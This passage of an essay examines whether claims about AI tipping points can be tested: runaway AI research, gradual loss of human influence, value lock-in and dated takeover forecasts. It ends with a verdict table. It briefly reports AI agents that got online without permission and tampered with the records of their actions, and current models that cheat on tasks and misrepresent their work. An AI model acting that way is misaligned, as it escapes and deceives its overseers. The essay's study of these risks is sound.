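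The failures matter because the tasks left to people limit how fast a project can go. Suppose that a research project is a chain of such tasks, that AI does its share instantly, and that people do the rest at their old speed. If AI does 23% of the tasks, the project takes 77% as long as before, so it runs 1.3 times as fast. At 46%, it runs 1.9 times as fast, so doubling AI's share increases the speed by only about 40%. At 90%, the project would run ten times as fast, and its speed would depend almost entirely on the last few tasks.

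Chan and colleagues reply that such bottlenecks need not stop an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They cite a model by Davidson and others in which this happens, though its loop includes hardware as well as software. They concede that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

The best outside evidence about a whole company comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Estimates of the new pace range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and the estimate drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR was confident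 that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

Outsiders can't check much of this and have to take the 80% largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that METR's report appeared when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's interests don't make METR wrong, and METR disclosed the redactions.

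Even a doubling that came entirely from AI would not show that research is running away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a model to show that a research system can speed up a great deal while its loop gain is below 1, for instance because the company has bought more computers. But if the gain is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to come back as a better research assistant, a small advantage needs at least 1.9 years to double, however fast the researchers work. A company could therefore pass a gain of 1 without noticing any acceleration for some time.

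Burtsev adds that anyone who studies a single company will miss the gains companies get from each other. Suppose two companies each have a loop gain of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each also gets a gain of 0.5 from the other's improvements, through papers, software and staff who change jobs. The gain for the pair is 1.1, so the two together would be running away even though neither would be on its own.

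#### Objections to the loop itself

Computing power may limit AI progress more than ideas do, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether a shortage of computing power would stop a software-only intelligence explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that it would if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It might not if researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Companies could help settle this because they know how well their small experiments have predicted their big ones.

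Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to the mathematics of the equation above, in which software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months when r is 1.39. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time each loop takes shrinks quickly towards zero. Suppose that AI doubles the speed of its own research in two years, then in one year, then in six months. Continued forever, that gives infinite speed after four years. But if no loop can take less than three months, which is about how long a large training run takes now, speed eventually doubles only every three months. It would then grow sixteenfold every year, but there would be no singularity.

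Ord's objection applies to only one of two claims about an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues define the term as capability that reaches infinity in finite time, and Ord gives good reasons to think this won't happen. For Chan and colleagues, it requires only that years of progress happen in months, which Ord's argument doesn't rule out. They agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits.

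Nathan Lambert makes the more practical case against a sudden takeoff in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He thinks AI is improving AI and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. His prediction fits a loop gain that is positive but stays below 1. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at optimising the benchmarks AI researchers use without getting much better at anything else. Research would then run away in a narrow sense, with perhaps little effect on most of civilization.

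#### How to test it

Companies could measure the return on AI capability directly, because old models still work. A company could randomly assign some teams to use last year's model for a month while the others use the newest one, then compare how much progress they make per point of capability. The teams would share code and ideas, so the comparison would understate the difference, but the experiment would deliberately lower capability, and companies could repeat it with every generation of models. If the return stayed well below 15% while AI took over nearly all the work, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

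Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for automated research in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in July 2026 were low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. The threshold needs to be more precise, since two informed parties can read it differently, but most tipping-point claims don't have one.

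Whether runaway research would be a point of no return is a separate question. Chan and colleagues warn that "the window for action may close" once it starts. They also propose that governments prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, so they evidently think some actions would still work if prepared beforehand. We would learn more about this from a pause drill at one data centre than from another estimate of r.

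### Gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could suffer a "global and permanent" disempowerment without any AI seizing power. They argue that institutions have served people partly out of need, since companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. They make rules that favor the AI-run parts of the economy, which then grow further. Similarly, in culture, AI-made content shapes what people come to want. These loops also reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and political decisions determine who can get wealthy.

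Atoosa Kasirzadeh, also writing in 2025, expects accumulated damage to wear down society's resilience until a shock causes a collapse that people cannot reverse. The damage would come from manipulation, insecurity, economic disruption, violations of rights, and surveillance that erodes trust. Jedlička reports that she compares this to a frog in slowly heated water.

Both accounts have a mechanism and a driver, which is the share of work and decisions that people hand to AI, but neither has a threshold. One is fairly easy to illustrate for Kasirzadeh's account. Suppose that a one-point rise in any of her five risks adds x points to each of the other four, so that the loop gain is 4x. If x is 0.1, an initial rise grows by about two-thirds in total and stops. If x is 0.2, it grows to five times its original size. The threshold is 0.25, above which the rise continues until something else limits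 it. Nobody has estimated x, so even a reader who accepts all her links cannot tell whether they would lead to a bad decade or a collapse.

Jedlička objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. The same arithmetic can account for this objection. With x at 0.3, the loop gain is 1.2. If public resistance takes away 0.3 points for every point of rise, the gain falls to 0.9 and the spiral dies out. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI may be stronger than earlier machine-breaking, because many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise. But he also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and who would defend it politically. They would push the gain back up. Researchers could measure the strength of both sides from surveys, donations and votes.

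One link in the economic loop is that governments that depend less on taxing their citizens might also listen to them less. Political scientists have tested this link on governments that live on oil revenue. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil exporters tend to be less democratic than other countries. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that growing oil income had made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one. These conflicting findings are a reason not to treat the link as obvious, though AI might replace most of the workforce, which oil never did.

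#### Indicators without a threshold

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and other capital, and the share of popular culture that AI creates. The most precise measurements so far come from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%.

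These figures show that people are doing less, but not that they are deciding less. A minister who writes none of her own letters may still run her department. Chan and colleagues point to the danger that people who no longer do the work will lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice when it goes wrong. They would then be deciding less too, but the figures for AI-written code don't show whether anyone has reached that point.

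A better state variable would be how closely decisions follow what people want. Researchers already estimate how often governments adopt policies that most voters support, and they could compare the results across countries and agencies that rely on AI to different degrees. Agencies could also test whether they can go back to deciding without AI. For one week a year, officials could decide welfare claims on their own and record how long each claim took and how often their decisions differed from the AI's. If officials got slower and worse at this every year, and hiring more of them did not help, the claim that people are permanently losing influence would be more credible. The claim would look weak if human influence held steady while AI's share of decisions rose from a tenth to a half.

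If resilience is wearing away, as Kasirzadeh's version holds, societies should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size, as a lake near its threshold does. Researchers could check how long hospitals take to restore services after a cyberattack, or how long public trust takes to recover after a scandal involving faked images. Slower recovery would not show where the threshold is, since systems can weaken without tipping, but steady or faster recovery would count against her account.

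Researchers can therefore test the separate links, and some have started to. The argument is otherwise serious, but "permanent" and "irreversible" are only metaphors until somebody specifies how much influence people would have to lose before they could not regain it, and what they would have tried in order to regain it.

### Lock-in of values or power

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the boldest claim about persistence in 2022. They argued that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work people can, would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that pursue them competently for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Most of the world's economic and military power would have to back such an institution at the start, they add. They do not predict that this will happen.

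The state variable is the set of values that governs the world, and the driver is the share of power behind one AI-run institution. The mechanism is mostly the removal of things that have ended past regimes. AI systems need not age, which would avoid the problem of rulers dying and being succeeded by people who want something else. A computer can compare each copy of a system with a stored original to catch the kind of drift from the founders' intentions that occurs among officials. Automated forces might fire on crowds when soldiers would refuse. Chan and colleagues make a related point about the near future, that automating key state functions could reduce the human cooperation needed to seize or consolidate power.

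Error correction is the strongest part of the argument. If each generation of officials kept 99.9% of the values it inherited, only about 37% of the founders' values would be left after a thousand generations. A digital institution can check every copy against the original and discard the faulty ones, so the losses don't accumulate. One objection is that someone must interpret the stored values in situations the founders never imagined, and interpretations can drift even if the text stays the same. Finnveden et al. answer that the institution could also keep copies of the original AI systems and consult them on interpretation.

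Researchers can test a premise of that answer now by having an AI system train a successor to hold the same goals, having the successor train another, and measuring how far the goals have moved after fifty generations. Current systems are not a promising start, because they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work, as Chan and colleagues note. But a failure today would not refute a claim about what more advanced AI could do.

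Nobody can confirm the persistence itself without waiting millions of years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's risk of collapse has to be below about one in 1.4 million per year. Surviving its first century would be weak evidence of this, because an institution with a 3% yearly risk, and so an expected life of 33 years, would also survive a century about one time in twenty. A century without a collapse therefore barely rules out a 3% risk at 95% confidence. To rule out anything worse than one in 1.4 million with the same confidence, observers would need more than four million years without a collapse.

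Waiting can refute the claim that a particular regime is now permanent much faster than it can confirm it. If the regime falls after twelve years, the claim is false. The claim that a permanent regime is feasible is harder to refute, because a defender can always say that the fallen regime was badly designed. To make the claim testable, the defender would have to name in advance the design features that matter, such as automated enforcement and copies checked against an original, and accept the quick collapse of a regime that had them all as evidence against it.

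People also use "lock-in" for something much milder. Jedlička takes the term from economic history, where it means that a choice becomes hard to reverse once routines and investments have built up around it. He suggests that early decisions about how to train AI models may leave "foundational imprints" that carry over to later models, as when some Chinese models reportedly refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects, in line with that country's content rules. Researchers could test this kind of lock-in within years by measuring how much of a refusal survives when a company changes its policy and retrains the model, and how much it costs to undo. But evidence that a choice is expensive to reverse does little to support the claim that one could be locked in for a million years.

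Chan and colleagues also describe opposing forces. AI capabilities spread from the leaders to others, which could help keep any one actor from getting too far ahead, and gains in defence could make the balance of power more stable. For policy, it is therefore useful to watch the drivers of a lock-in, because they change before it happens. These are how much of the most advanced AI one company or government controls, and how many people would have to cooperate in a seizure of power.

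### Forecasts with a date

A date makes a claim more testable, but a single date helps only a little. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported from the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Suppose that "high" means 20%, and that a sceptic puts the risk at 2%. If there is no takeover by November 2029, the pessimist will have given that outcome a probability of 80% and the sceptic 98%. The odds that the pessimist had the better forecast are then multiplied by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. Someone who initially trusted both equally would now put the chance that the pessimist had the better forecast at 45%.

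A takeover would shift the odds tenfold against the sceptic, though people might not survive to record it. A three-year forecast period that passes without a takeover is only weak evidence for the sceptic. It would take more than eleven such periods in a row, or about 34 years, to shift the odds tenfold in the sceptic's favour.

The word "high" makes the forecast even harder to test. If Christiano meant 60%, three quiet years would shift the odds by a factor of 0.41, which is real evidence against the forecast. A listener who doesn't know the number can't say afterwards how wrong the forecast was.

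Some dated warnings are hardly forecasts. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in September that AI agents acting as a swarm might be capable of an internet takeover within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The warning may well have been worth giving, but the absence of a takeover by September 2027 would not show that it was wrong. Companies may have spent more time on safeguards, or agents may have been capable of a takeover without carrying one out.

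The forecast also needs to define a takeover of the internet. As Chan and colleagues describe the attack on Hugging Face, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Most people would not call that a takeover of the internet. The forecaster should say, before the next incident, how many machines the agents would have to control and for how long.

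Forecasters can test their views on events short of the catastrophe. Suppose that a pessimist and a sceptic agree on ten such events for the next three years, such as agents keeping a copy of themselves running outside a company's control for a month. The pessimist gives each a 50% chance and the sceptic 20%. If five of the ten happen, the odds shift by a factor of about nine towards the pessimist. If only two happen, they shift by a factor of about seven towards the sceptic. The calculation assumes that the events are independent, which they wouldn't quite be. Somebody could also be right about all ten and still wrong about whether they lead to a takeover. Even so, forecasters would learn more from three years of such questions than from three decades of waiting for the single event.

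A forecaster should also lower the estimated risk as the deadline approaches. A steady risk that adds up to 20% over three years is about 7% a year, so after one year without a takeover, the chance of one before the original deadline should have dropped to about 14%, unless there has been bad news. Someone who repeats a 20% forecast for the next three years every year may have good reasons, but should be able to say what the bad news was.

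### The verdicts

| Claim | State variable | Driver | What would count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People lose skills to AI for good | What people can do unaided at a named task | Capability of available AI | The skill returns within a stated time after people give up AI | Testable one skill at a time, only in part for the world; permanence not shown |
| Groups of AI agents tip to an opinion and keep it | Balance of opinions in the group | Number of agents with a fixed opinion | The group goes back when the fixed agents leave | Confirmed for some models, topics and wordings; an analogy for people |
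| AI research runs away | Quality of AI software | Share of research that AI can do | Each capability point still adds well under 15% to research when AI does nearly all the work | Testable in part, mostly with data that companies hold; loop gain roughly 0.6 on a 2026 estimate |
| People gradually and permanently lose influence | How closely decisions follow what people want | Share of work and decisions handed to AI | Influence holds steady while AI's share grows | Links testable; no threshold, so "permanent" is still a metaphor |
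| Values or rulers become locked in | Which values govern | Share of power behind one AI-run institution | The institution falls or changes its values before a stated date | Parts of the mechanism testable now; persistence only by waiting |
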